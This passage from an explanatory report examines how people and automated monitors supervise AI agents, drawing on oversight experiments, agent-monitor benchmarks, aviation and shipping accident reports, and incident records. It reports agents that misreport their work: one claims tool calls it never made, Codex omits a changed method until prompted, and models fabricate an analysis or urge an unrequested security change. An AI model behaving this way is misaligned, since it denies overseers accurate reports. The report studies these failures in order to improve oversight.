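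How people interpret a correction may depend on whether they think it will last. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes. An online experiment on advisers that erred found that the extra loss of reliance on a familiar algorithm was offset when people were shown that the adviser could learn. The refund repair doesn't show that ability, since the model may make the same mistake next Monday, so telling the manager that the system had "learned" from it would be misleading. A more useful message would name the fault and what remains to be done: "Refunds counted as sales in first draft. Fixed this week, instructions unchanged."

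### Planted test cases

Threat image projection, the airport system mentioned in the previous section, inserts images of weapons into luggage scans. Screeners who report an inserted image examine the bag again without it, and those who clear the bag get a message saying they missed it. The software records each result.

These records let an airport estimate how often its screeners catch threats, which it cannot learn from outcomes. If nobody tried to smuggle a bomb through last year, no bombs got through, whether the screeners would have found 90 percent of them or 30 percent. But if a screener finds 160 of 200 planted weapons, the airport can estimate that screener's catch rate at 80 percent, give or take about 6 points. In 2007, Schwaninger, Hofer and Wetter used such records to test a computer-based training program. Screeners who had trained with it found more of the projected threats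 at work, including kinds of item they had not practised on.

That study measured the effect of the training and used the projected images only as a test. It is much harder to establish whether the images themselves help screeners find more real weapons, because real attempts are so rare. The earlier results on planted targets, from the laboratory and from breast screening, are mixed.

Planted images also test only part of a screener's job. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had got mock weapons or explosives past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. In one attempt, a scanner alarm went off, but the officers who then searched the investigator by hand missed a fake bomb taped to his back. Planting images in baggage scans doesn't test how well officers search people by hand. Similarly, planting refund mistakes in a sales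 report would test whether a manager checks the totals, but not whether they would notice that a database query had left out a day's orders.

Companies test office workers in this way too, by sending them fake phishing emails. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes ten such campaigns, run over eight months with more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation. The campaigns gave the organisation a good measure of how often staff fell for the emails, but employees who received training after falling for one did barely better in later tests than employees who received none.

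Even the measurement would be weak for a single manager. If the company planted an error in one Monday report in ten, the manager would receive about five a year. Finding all five would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the manager catches at least 55 percent of such errors. A company with 200 managers could pool 1,000 tests and estimate the average catch rate to within about 3 points, if the planted errors were as hard to spot as real ones. It could also use the planted errors to compare managers who have a list of repaired errors with those who don't, as the previous section proposed.

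Planted errors also avoid part of the problem with showing real ones, because they are not evidence against the pipeline. A manager who misses one learns that they have stopped checking carefully. It is uncertain whether people keep planted errors separate from real ones, since a manager who has just found a wrong total may remember the error better than the message that it was a test.

The evidence favours telling supervisors which results to doubt. People judged answers better when they saw how uncertain each one was, and planting targets in laboratory tasks helped people detect similar targets, but not others. Showing people a better forecaster's errors led them to make worse choices, and frequent false alarms weakened their response to alarms in general. Explaining why an aid might err raised trust whether or not that trust was warranted. A manager would therefore probably find "checked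 twice, North total still uncertain because of refunds" more useful than "3 errors corrected".

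## Experiments with people supervising AI agents

People in the experiments described so far watched gauges, searched images or chose between forecasts. Someone who supervises an agent mostly reads finished work, which can look right even when it isn't. In several experiments from 2026, people did this kind of supervision.

### Code that passes its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote its code directly into the file. Participants could inspect, test or edit the code, or question the agent, but could move on only after the code passed a set of automatic checks. They were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions.

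In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a silent defect, meaning that the code passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. In the remaining two, the code visibly failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem.

One silent defect closely resembles the refund mistake in the sales run. The agent's code was supposed to add up each member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen the full charge instead of zero. Nine of the 12 people who had this task fixed the defect. In another task, the code merged back-to-back classes into one long class, and only 1 of 12 people fixed that defect. Overall, people resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent.

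This is close to the 33 percent of misses that people noticed in the 1993 experiment with a constantly reliable program. People here had more reason to be suspicious, though, because a third of the agent's first versions had a silent defect and another third visibly failed. A supervisor whose pipeline delivers errors in 4 percent of tasks gets far fewer reminders that the agent can fail.

People were also confident in defective code, giving confidence ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79 percent) where they failed to resolve a silent defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The 16 people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher on the task where they resolved it. People also spent longer on tasks where they resolved the defect (10.8 minutes versus 5.8), though some of that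 time presumably went into the repair.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got with each silent defect.

| Furthest step | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a particular requirement, but not the broken one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
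| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 29 of the 43 misses, people never tested a particular requirement. When their own tests produced evidence of the defect, they fixed it in 26 of 35 cases. This supports the claim that supervisors would use evidence if they had it, but these people found the evidence by suspecting the right problem. Someone who received the same evidence in a log might pay less attention to it.

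Advanced programmers also did better than beginners, resolving 8 of 14 silent defects compared with 2 of 12. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A log entry such as "first version ignored refunds" might help beginners most, because they would know what to test, but the experiment did not include one.

### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues write that people readily identified faulty code when the failure was visible. The experiment's design made this almost certain, because a comment named the problem and nobody could continue until the checks passed. They report no resolution rate for these tasks to compare with the 39 percent for silent defects.

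The experiment showed little sign that a visible failure made people check later work more carefully. They resolved 39 percent of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round of three tasks, and 40 percent of those that came after it. In interviews before the experiment, however, one regular AI user recalled that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

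The researchers found a difference only when they considered whether the agent had completed a task correctly between a visible failure and a silent defect. People caught 12 of 24 silent defects that immediately followed a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the two. This would be consistent with people becoming more cautious after a visible failure, then relaxing as soon as the agent gets something right.

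The evidence for such a burst is weak. Only six people had a correct task in between, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. The difference remained after they allowed for how hard each defect was to find. But the two groups' counts add up to 13 catches, while the overall rate of 40 percent implies 14. If the missing catch belongs to the smaller group, the difference could easily be due to chance. The paper's significance test fits better if the catch belongs to the larger group.

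The overall comparison is also a weak test of whether visible failures have any effect. Everyone worked through two rounds with the same order of conditions, so they had all seen a visible failure by the second round. About half of the silent defects counted as coming "before" a visible failure therefore appeared after participants had already seen one in the first round.

After the first round, people also learned how their three solutions had performed. In the second round, they resolved 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36. They were no more likely than before to go beyond the compulsory checks, but they recognised the defect more often. Their confidence barely changed. One participant reported checking more thoroughly after learning that a seemingly fine solution had failed. The improvement resembles the training effect in the spacecraft experiment by Bahner and colleagues, but everyone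 got this feedback, so practice could also explain it.

Suppose a visible failure does raise the chance of catching a silent error in the next task from 9 to 50 percent, and has no effect after that. If 4 percent of tasks contain a silent error, people would have to deal with about 60 visible failures to catch one more silent error. Leaving errors unrepaired to keep supervisors alert would therefore seldom be worthwhile. If reporting repaired errors had the same effect, it would be a much less burdensome way to keep them alert.

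### Full traces and summaries

A system can avoid hiding anything by showing the supervisor everything the agent did. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested this with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser and displays its plan, each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who already knew about agents.

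In the first study, people ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate, which is a fallback in the sense used here. Only three people noticed, and none of them got the correct answer. Many participants found the trace long and repetitive, and several preferred to look mainly at the final result.

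The trace could also be wrong. One person ordering a pizza read in the trace that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart in the browser contained two.

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A written answer linked each claim to a screenshot. A specification listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with a tick for each requirement met. People judged whether finished answers were correct, and they could still open the full trace.

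| Display | Wrong answers judged properly | Correct answers judged properly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Answer with linked screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's approach looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". These people inferred a correct result from a sensible process, which is the reverse of the mistake Kirgis and colleagues warn about, inferring a sound process from a correct result. The flowchart may have encouraged this by showing the plan without the details of how the agent carried it out. But the ranking could partly reflect which tasks were easier, because each display came with different tasks, and each percentage for wrong answers is based on only 23 judgements.

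The third study was better controlled. Twelve new participants judged some answers using the ordinary trace and others using a new display that linked a specification to the relevant parts of the trace. They could use the web freely and received a reminder after five minutes.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time taken when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
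| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The accuracy figures correspond to 35 correct judgements out of 48 with the ordinary trace and 37 with the new display. The reported averages imply that people accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display, so the new one did not help them catch more errors. The small gain came from correct answers, of which people rejected two with the ordinary trace and none with the new display. With so few people, the time saving could be due to chance. The rise in confidence is better supported, though its size is very uncertain.

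These results are evidence against simply showing supervisors the full trace. The ordinary trace showed every step the agent recorded, yet people who spent almost four minutes on each answer still accepted nearly half of the wrong ones. A sales manager is unlikely to spend that long on the trace behind a one-page report. Shortening the trace creates another problem, because whoever writes the summary has to know which details matter. The researchers' display relied on the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, people saw a green tick beside it. The researchers suggest that these ticks may have contributed to the misplaced confidence.

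A list of repaired errors might reassure a manager in the same way. A manager who saw "Refunds corrected" with a tick beside it could be less likely to recompute the total for North, even if the reviewer had missed another refund.

Extra information doesn't always have this effect. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports three studies of people who received a model's predictions. In one, adding an explanation raised confidence without improving accuracy further. But on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, people who saw a language model's explanations were the best at both accepting its correct answers and overriding its wrong ones. Readers can check the argument in an explanation of a logic question, but they can't tell from a description of an agent's web search which pages it failed to visit.

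Participants in the second study valued the list of assumptions, and some used it to find errors. A supervisor who reads an entry such as "youth price estimated because the website did not list it" knows what to look up. A person or program would still have to find such assumptions among hundreds of recorded actions.

### Automatic monitors

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests how well models can monitor agents' work. Given a software project or a record of an agent's work, a model has to identify the consequential choices that a user should verify, along with the evidence for them. The benchmark has three parts with 100 examples each. The study tested eight models, first with the raw material and then with the help of a program that groups related evidence and links it to its source. Scores run from 0 to 1.

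| Part | What the monitor has to identify | Raw material | Organised evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Important behaviour that an incomplete task description leaves open | 0.12–0.49 | 0.22–0.56 |
| SilentSwap | Code that departs from its documentation but passes the existing tests | 0.13–0.69 | 0.16–0.73 |
| FeedbackTrace | A decision to which a real user later objected | 0.26–0.51 | 0.28–0.52 |

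FeedbackTrace comes closest to a supervisor's situation. Its examples are real sessions with coding agents, cut off just before the user complained. The best monitor scored only slightly above one half. The examples leave out choices that no user noticed. Those choices matter most to someone worried about hidden errors, and they may be harder to find. Two other models graded the answers in the table, and they sometimes disagreed about how much it helped to organise the evidence.

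Long records made the task harder for models, as they had for people. Three of the models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in an average of 67 percent of cases on the shortest third of the FeedbackTrace sessions, compared with 42 percent on the longest third.

A monitor that people rely on also has to avoid flagging sessions with nothing to report. Sun and colleagues tested this for three models, using 50 sessions with a decision worth disclosing and 50 without. With organised evidence, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94 percent of the sessions that warranted disclosure, but also 84 percent of those that didn't. GLM-5.3 was more selective, flagging 54 percent of the sessions that warranted disclosure and 16 percent of the others.

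How useful GLM-5.3 would be depends on how common consequential decisions are. If 50 of 1,000 sessions contained one, it would correctly flag 27 sessions and wrongly flag 152. Only 15 percent of its alerts would be justified, a rate low enough to lead to alarm fatigue. If a quarter of sessions contained one, just over half of its alerts would be justified. Newer models may do better, but they would need a much lower false alarm rate to be useful where such decisions are rare.

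Sun and colleagues also connected their program to OpenAI's Codex, where it prompted the agent to review its own work. In one of the five cases they describe, the code for an experiment gave each problem its own random seed, a number that fixes the program's random choices. After a failure, the code fell back on running the problems one after another, which changed how it set the seeds. The run could still finish, but it no longer followed the planned method. Codex did not disclose this without the review, but with the review it told the user about the change and restored the original seeds.

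A retry log entry such as "parallel run failed, completed serially" would have looked as harmless as the timeout in the sales run. The review's criterion was whether the recovery had changed the method, the data or the test conditions, which is a better basis for choosing what to report than the number of attempts. But five selected cases can't show how often such a review finds the important changes, and they include no measure of whether users made better decisions.

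A person can also notice things that a monitor reading code and logs may miss. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) recorded who introduced and who caught errors in three experiments that a human ran with a team of agents. The lead agent introduced 45 to 61 percent of the errors and caught 41 to 48 percent, including many of its own. Among errors missed by whoever introduced them, the human often caught about as many as the lead agent. Agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical sense. The sales manager may similarly know that North had a bad week before seeing any trace.

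### The missing experiment

No published experiment with AI agents appears to vary only whether supervisors learn about errors the agent has already repaired. Studies of robots and human advisers are similar, but they measure trust.

In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Some people saw it succeed at once, some saw it fail, and others saw it fail and then succeed. Before and after the video, they chose to bet two dollars on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence in that choice. The researchers combined the two answers into a score from −5 to 5.

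Trust scores fell by an average of 1.6 points among people who saw the robot only fail. They rose by an average of 1.1 points among people who saw it succeed, with no detectable difference between those who had first seen it fail and those who had not. A video of a success alone looks the same as one with an earlier failure cut out, so this comparison is close to a pipeline designer's choice between showing and hiding corrected errors. But only about 30 people watched each video. Scores rose by 0.2 points when the robot first failed to grip the bottle and by 1.3 when it succeeded at once, so the study could have missed a moderate loss of trust.

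Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, found that people trusted a human adviser less after seeing the adviser make a mistake, even though it was corrected. The 157 participants played students who were planning their courses with the adviser. In half of the versions, the adviser at first overlooked an invalid course, and then either the adviser caught the mistake using a rule book or an AI assistant pointed it out. Every student ended up with a valid schedule. Participants who had seen the mistake were also less willing to use the adviser again, and they did not trust the AI more for having caught it.

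The two results may differ because a bet on the robot's next attempt depends only on whether it will succeed, while a rating of an adviser may also reflect how competent and careful the adviser seems. Neither study gave people a later error to find, so neither can show whether seeing a repaired error made people better supervisors or only changed how much they trusted the robot or adviser.

*REX* (Lee, Praveena and Mutlu, 2024) studied robots that adapt when they can't carry out a request as given, for example by putting groceries on a table because someone is painting the counter. The online study compared robots that made no such repair with robots that made one and gave one of three explanations. It did not include robots that made a repair without disclosing it, so it can't separate the benefit of the repair from the effect of being told about it.

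The monitoring experiment proposed earlier would fill the gap, because its two groups differ only in whether they get a list of repaired errors. The experiments with agents suggest several improvements to its design.

- **A third group with a general warning.** Any message might make people more careful for a while. If a specific list works no better than "please check these figures", its details are not helping. *CRiDiT* (2026), which tracked people's trust while an AI system's performance varied, found that a constant warning had almost no visible effect, but its designers did not assign the interventions at random.
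- **Different delays.** Some undetected errors should come right after a listed repair and others after several reports without one. This would test whether caution fades as quickly as the small comparison by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests.
- **Other work to do.** People should have a second task that competes for their time, because a manager who does nothing except check reports is unusual.
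- **Decisions as well as detection.** Participants should also decide whether to let the pipeline calculate commissions and whether to have someone rewrite its instructions. A list of repairs could improve these decisions even if it did not help anyone find an error in a particular report.

The researchers would also have to record checking time and confidence. If people with the list caught more errors of the listed kind without rejecting more correct reports, that would favour disclosure. If they caught no more errors and made no better decisions, that would strengthen the case for treating recovered errors as noise. People with the list might even catch fewer errors if it reassured them, as the green ticks may have done.

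Such an experiment would need far more people than studies of agents have included so far. Suppose the list raised the share of errors that people caught from 40 to 55 percent. If each person had one chance to catch an error of the listed kind, researchers would need about 170 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

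## Accident reports and incident records

Until someone runs that experiment, the closest evidence about supervision in real work comes from accident investigations and incident records. These describe faults that arose on their own in systems people relied on, but they leave out faults that nobody found.

### A fallback at sea

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes how the cruise ship left Bermuda for Boston around noon on June 9, 1995, with 1,509 people on board. About 52 minutes later, the antenna cable of its GPS receiver came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one and the ship's heading and speed. The autopilot steered by these estimates, which did not account for wind or current. About 33 hours later, the ship ran aground near Nantucket, 17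 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The ship might have been safer if the receiver had stopped working. The autopilot's designers expected a failed receiver to send blank fields or an unchanging position, and an unchanging position would have set off an alarm. Instead, the fallback supplied a plausible, moving position. It also produced several signs that something was wrong, but none had any effect.

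| Sign of the fallback | Why it had no effect |
|---|---|
| Chirps lasting one second in total | The receiver was in the chart room, away from the officers' console |
| Small letters, "SOL" and "DR", on the receiver's screen | Officers copied the coordinates from this screen without noticing the letters |
| A marker in the data that labelled the position invalid | The autopilot's designers had not programmed it to read the marker |
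| A switch for an external alarm | The installer had not connected an alarm |
| An alarm for disagreement between the receiver and the autopilot's own estimate | Both now relied on the same heading and speed readings, so they agreed |

The last of these alarms failed for the same reason that a reviewer agent fails when it shares the first model's mistakes. The captain required the officers to plot the ship's position by hand every hour, but this check had the same weakness because they took the coordinates from the faulty receiver.

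A second, independent radio receiver was apparently working throughout the voyage and showed the right position when the ship ran aground. If the ship drifted steadily, at about half a mile an hour, the positions from the two receivers would have differed by more than the usual mile within a few hours. One officer testified that the positions were about a mile apart on the last afternoon, when the true gap was probably over ten miles. The NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately comparing them.

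In the last hours the crew also had evidence from outside the navigation system. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar where the map display predicted one and assumed it marked the entrance to the shipping lane. It was probably a different buoy, about 17 miles to the west. The next officer on watch never saw the second buoy on the route but told the captain he had, later explaining that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported red lights, then blue and white water ahead, but the officer took no action.

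The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, the system's design, poor training, and the last officer's failure to respond to warning signs. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the ship's owner, notes that the owner had not bought the training the autopilot's manufacturer offered.

The accident is good evidence that correction can remove a warning, because the fallback prevented the symptom that would have set off an alarm. It also gives some reason to doubt that reporting corrections is enough. The receiver displayed its fallback in letters that the officers understood, but the same letters had appeared whenever the satellite signal briefly dropped out, and the NTSB suggests that the officers had learned to pay them little attention. The agency recommended alarms that continue until someone silences them.

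### An engine failure and a level wing

On February 19, 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 bound for Los Angeles, was at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine lost power. With more thrust on the left, the plane tended to turn and roll to the right. The autopilot held the wings level by turning the control wheel left, but it could not use the rudder, which pilots normally use to counter uneven thrust.

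The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) uses flight recorder data to trace the autopilot's growing correction. At first, the autopilot turned the wheel 6 to 10 degrees. By the end it was holding about 23 degrees, roughly the most it could apply, and the plane began to roll anyway.

For most of the 3 minutes and 40 seconds from the start of the trouble until the captain disconnected the autopilot, the main instruments showed little sign of this. The attitude indicator, which shows whether the wings are level, showed them level or nearly level, and the heading changed by only about 4 degrees. The control wheel did show how much the autopilot was correcting, but the captain, who was watching the falling airspeed, was not holding the wheel and did not routinely look at it.

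The plane had rolled more than 45 degrees to the right by the time the captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. It entered cloud and fell more than 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes before the captain regained control. Two of the 274 people on board suffered serious injuries.

The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control", but it named the captain's preoccupation with the engine trouble and failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, and overreliance on the autopilot as a contributing one. The masking was incomplete, because in roughly the last 20 seconds the attitude indicator, right beside the airspeed indicator the captain was watching, showed the bank growing from 20 to more than 45 degrees.

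The crash of American Eagle Flight 4184 in Indiana on October 31, 1994, which killed all 68 people on board, is weaker evidence of masking. The plane had been circling in icing conditions and was descending on autopilot when it suddenly rolled, according to the FAA's account, *Avions de Transport Regional 72-212*. Its ice protection system was working (Flight Safety Foundation, *Hazardous Ice*), but the NTSB (1996) found that a ridge of ice had formed beyond the area the system cleared. The ridge disturbed the air over the ailerons, the wing surfaces that control roll, and they moved without any command. The autopilot disconnected and the plane went into a dive.

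The NTSB called this reversal of the forces on the ailerons "sudden and unexpected", which doesn't fit an autopilot slowly reaching its limit. The pilots could not feel the controls while the autopilot was on, but there may have been little to feel until the last moment. The ice protection system is a closer parallel to an agent's checker than the autopilot is, because it removed only the ice it could reach.

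Investigators also disagreed about who was to blame. The FAA republished both findings in 2022. The NTSB (2022) finds that the accident might not have happened if the FAA had acted more positively on icing recommendations from 1981. The French investigation bureau, the BEA (2022), blames the crew for staying in known icing conditions against company policy.

### Poor feedback or too much automation

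In a 1990 essay, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman used the China Airlines accident to argue that poor feedback was at fault, not too much automation. He asked readers to imagine that the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead of the autopilot. A first officer who had to hold the wheel further and further to the left would probably have mentioned it. The autopilot made the same corrections without reporting them, so the problem was already large when the captain took over.

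Norman's remedy differs from the one in the accident report. The NTSB pointed out that the captain's training recommended disconnecting the autopilot when the engine trouble began, which would have let the captain feel the problem but removed the autopilot's correction. If Norman was right, the autopilot could have kept correcting as long as it also showed how close it was to its limit. The recommendations after the *Royal Majesty* grounding are closer to Norman's view, because they keep the automation and add persistent alarms, clear displays of the mode in use, and comparisons between independent receivers.

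An agent pipeline could apply this principle to its retry limits. Suppose the sales manager's pipeline allows up to five drafts of each report. It needs two drafts in a typical week in March, three in April and four in May. The manager receives a correct report every Monday and sees no sign of trouble until a report needs more than five drafts. A monthly note of the average number of drafts would show the trend early enough to find its cause.

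Feedback alone might not have prevented either accident. The aircraft's attitude indicator showed the roll in the final seconds before the captain took over, but the captain was concentrating on another instrument. The ship's lookouts reported what they saw, but the officer trusted the map display more. The persistent alarm that the NTSB recommended deals with inattention better than disbelief, because someone who notices an alarm may still not believe it.

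### Eight weeks of one agent system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) provides something similar to accident reports for an AI agent. Wei Wu, an independent researcher, runs a personal assistant that uses language models from eight providers. About 40 scheduled jobs collect material, look for patterns in it and send digests to Wu through messaging apps. Wu documented 22 incidents between April 9 and June 2, 2026, in which the system was failing, or had failed, while every automated indicator showed it as healthy.

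Wu reports that these silences lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, although one outage in the paper lasted only nine hours. In the 13-hour case, the agent saved notes under a file name that the surrounding software reserved for a special purpose. The software then had the model answer every message with a fixed code and removed that code before delivery, so the user got no replies. In the 60-day case, backups to an external drive failed because the operating system denied access. It also denied the diagnostic tools access, so they returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal.

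A person reading the output found about 70 percent of the silent failures, with reactions such as "this digest looks shallow". The system's 4,286 tests and 827 other checks kept passing through most of the incidents. Wu's choice of cases partly explains this contrast, because a fault that a test caught never became a silent incident. The 70 percent figure is also rough. But Wu has since set aside half an hour a week to read the output as a user would, and reports that this still finds more than the automated checks do.

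This gives some support to judging a system by its results, since Wu found faults in them that the internal checks had missed. The sales manager could not expect the same success, because Wu had built the system, knew what a normal digest looked like and was looking for failures.

Several of the incidents involved fallbacks that hid a fault or used up a reserve.

- **An unread log.** A component could not find a file and fell back to working without a filter for five days. It wrote a line in its log about the fallback, but nobody read it.
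- **A substitute that looked real.** When a model call failed, a weekly review job fell back on a simple text filter. The filter passed off leftover headings as a review, and the job's status file recorded that a model had written it. The results looked plausible enough to get past casual inspection for weeks.
- **An exhausted reserve.** After the main model provider became unavailable, daytime jobs switched to a fallback provider and used up its free quota. The evening digest then failed two days in a row. Each layer of software dropped part of the explanation, so Wu received only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway".

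In the last case, the fallback worked well for the daytime jobs, but its success left the evening job unprotected. A voting system with an unnoticed broken module is similarly unprotected.

Wu's system used a retry helper, a small piece of shared code, to fix one silent failure, but the helper caused a worse one. Twenty scripts that used it were set to stop at the first failure code, which a program returns when it fails. When the helper passed on such a code, the scripts stopped partway through without any alert.

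### How an error message became an industry analysis

One of the digests contained a confident analysis of a crisis that had never happened. It began with a single malformed character.

1. Every night, a job went through about 290 notes and had a model look for interesting signals in them. One note, copied from a website, contained the malformed character.
2. The character cut off a request to the model midway. The software that relays requests to model providers rejected it with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
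3. The job wrote this message to the same output channel as its results. The script that collected the results therefore saved the error text as if it were something the model had found in the notes.
4. A second model call received the saved material, with instructions to find connections between different fields. It produced an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after a company that hosts AI models.
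5. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

Wu broke this chain by sending diagnostic messages to a separate channel, a change of three characters in one line of code. Wu also made the system clean up malformed characters and added instructions not to invent facts.

In the experiments with broken tools, agents coped better with explicit error messages than with plausible wrong data. Here the pipeline produced an explicit error message, but the second model received it as data. A harness therefore has to pass on both the text of an error and the fact that it is an error. Wu compares such cases to gray failure, except that the user receives convincing false information rather than just no warning.

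Keeping an error in the conversation can also cause trouble if nothing distinguishes it from ordinary messages. In another incident, the system stored an automatic alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. Thirty-six minutes later, the user asked an unrelated question about the system's design. The model replied that it had received a follow-up task from the alert and told the user to change a security setting on the computer.

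Wu counts four of the 22 incidents as fabrications and argues that this kind of failure is specific to systems built on language models. But one of the four was the weekly review, in which an ordinary text filter produced the misleading output. A badly designed fallback can also produce a false report, although a language model can write a more convincing one.

### Breaking things to test the alarms

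Wu requires someone to test every new check by introducing the fault it is supposed to detect, confirming that the alarm goes off, and then removing the fault.

In one such test, a new check passed although the fault was present. The program that ran the checks looked for their code in one field of a configuration file, but 67 existing checks had it in another. For months, the program had run those checks as empty ones and recorded them all as passing. A similar test might have revealed that the Alto 2's memory error detection was not working.

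A single planted fault shows only that an alarm can go off. Measuring a reviewer agent's catch rate takes many planted errors, and people can plant only the faults they have thought of. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand could have caught none of them fully and two in part. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. Wu judged that the checks added afterwards would block most or all faults of the same kind in 13 of the 15 cases. The checks in this system were therefore much better at preventing repeats than at catching new problems, and the person reading the digests was most useful for catching the new ones.

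The study covers only one system. The system's operators, Wu and Anthropic's Claude, classified the incidents, and no independent person checked their classifications. Claude also helped build the system and drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. The study could include only failures that someone had found and fully investigated, so it may miss those that went unnoticed longest. It also leaves out failures that were immediately visible and errors that the system repaired without harm. It therefore can't show what share of the system's faults became silent failures, or whether retries and fallbacks prevented more trouble than they caused.

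### Bug reports and endless loops

Public bug reports cover more systems in less depth. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 32,373 issue reports about the coding agents Codex and Gemini-CLI and the agent frameworks LangChain and CrewAI. They read 3,037 of these by hand and found 255 bugs that depended both on a particular reply from the model and on how the harness handled it.

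| Symptom | Codex | Gemini-CLI | LangChain | CrewAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent error | 56 | 33 | 5 | 14 | 108 |
| Crash | 2 | 23 | 37 | 9 | 71 |
| Error text in place of an answer | 6 | 14 | 2 | 12 | 34 |
| Retry loop | 11 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 33 |
| Hang | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Silent errors were the most common symptom, at 42 percent of the 255 bugs. In one, an agent reported starting a program, opening the browser's developer tools and inspecting a network request, but it had no permission to use those tools and the harness had no record of the calls. The true share of silent errors among such bugs is probably higher, because users can report only the errors they notice. The figure does not apply to agent bugs in general, because these bugs are a narrow group.

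The same mistake by a model can look different to users of different harnesses. When a model called a tool with an unexpected value, LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 reported cases. CrewAI showed the user the raw error text in 5 of 7. Gemini-CLI often returned the error to the model to try again, and 13 of its 29 cases ended in a retry loop. This comparison makes retries look worse than they are, because users don't file a bug report when the second attempt works. Gemini-CLI may have repaired many more such mistakes without its users knowing.

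Retries also made one failure more visible. When Gemini-CLI received an empty reply from its model, it used to drop the user's latest request and continue without reporting the failure. Its developers changed the harness to retry the request a limited number of times and show an error message if every attempt fails.

Users sometimes ask for failure reports and don't get them. In one case, a Codex agent wrote that it was continuing its work when its run had already ended. One user proposed a notice whenever a run stops unexpectedly. A developer answered that they could do little except improve the model through training.

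A retry loop without a limit may never report a failure. For *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a program that scans an agent's code for loops that could keep calling models or tools forever. They ran it on 6,549 projects and confirmed 68 such loops in 47 of them, including 17 caused by unlimited retries. One project asks a model for a plan, discards the error if the reply has the wrong format, and asks again. If the model never gets the format right, the user receives neither a plan nor an error message, and the cost of the model calls keeps growing.

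Fewer than 1 percent of the projects had a confirmed loop of this kind, so most developers seem to set limits or use a framework that does. But the scan covered only loops that are recognisable in the code, and it may have missed some of those. Hou and colleagues identified the loops without watching them run, so their count doesn't show how often users encounter one. The count also excludes loops that stop after three attempts and deliver a result without mentioning the first two, although these loops matter more to a supervisor like the sales manager.

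### The accidents that did not happen

The engine that failed on the China Airlines flight had also lost power on two flights in the previous four days. Each time, the crew dealt with the problem and the plane reached its destination. The two earlier flights appear in an accident report only because a later flight nearly crashed. Autopilots correct for gusts and uneven thrust every day, and investigators have no reason to write about flights that end normally.

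Accident reports can't show whether masking causes more harm than it prevents. Suppose a system develops 10,000 faults. With automatic correction, operators see none of them, and 50 lead to accidents. Without it, they see them all, and 200 lead to accidents. Investigators of the corrected system would find a masked fault behind each of its 50 accidents and might reasonably blame the masking each time, although correction had prevented 150 others. If the numbers were reversed, with 200 accidents under correction and 50 without it, the individual reports could read the same.

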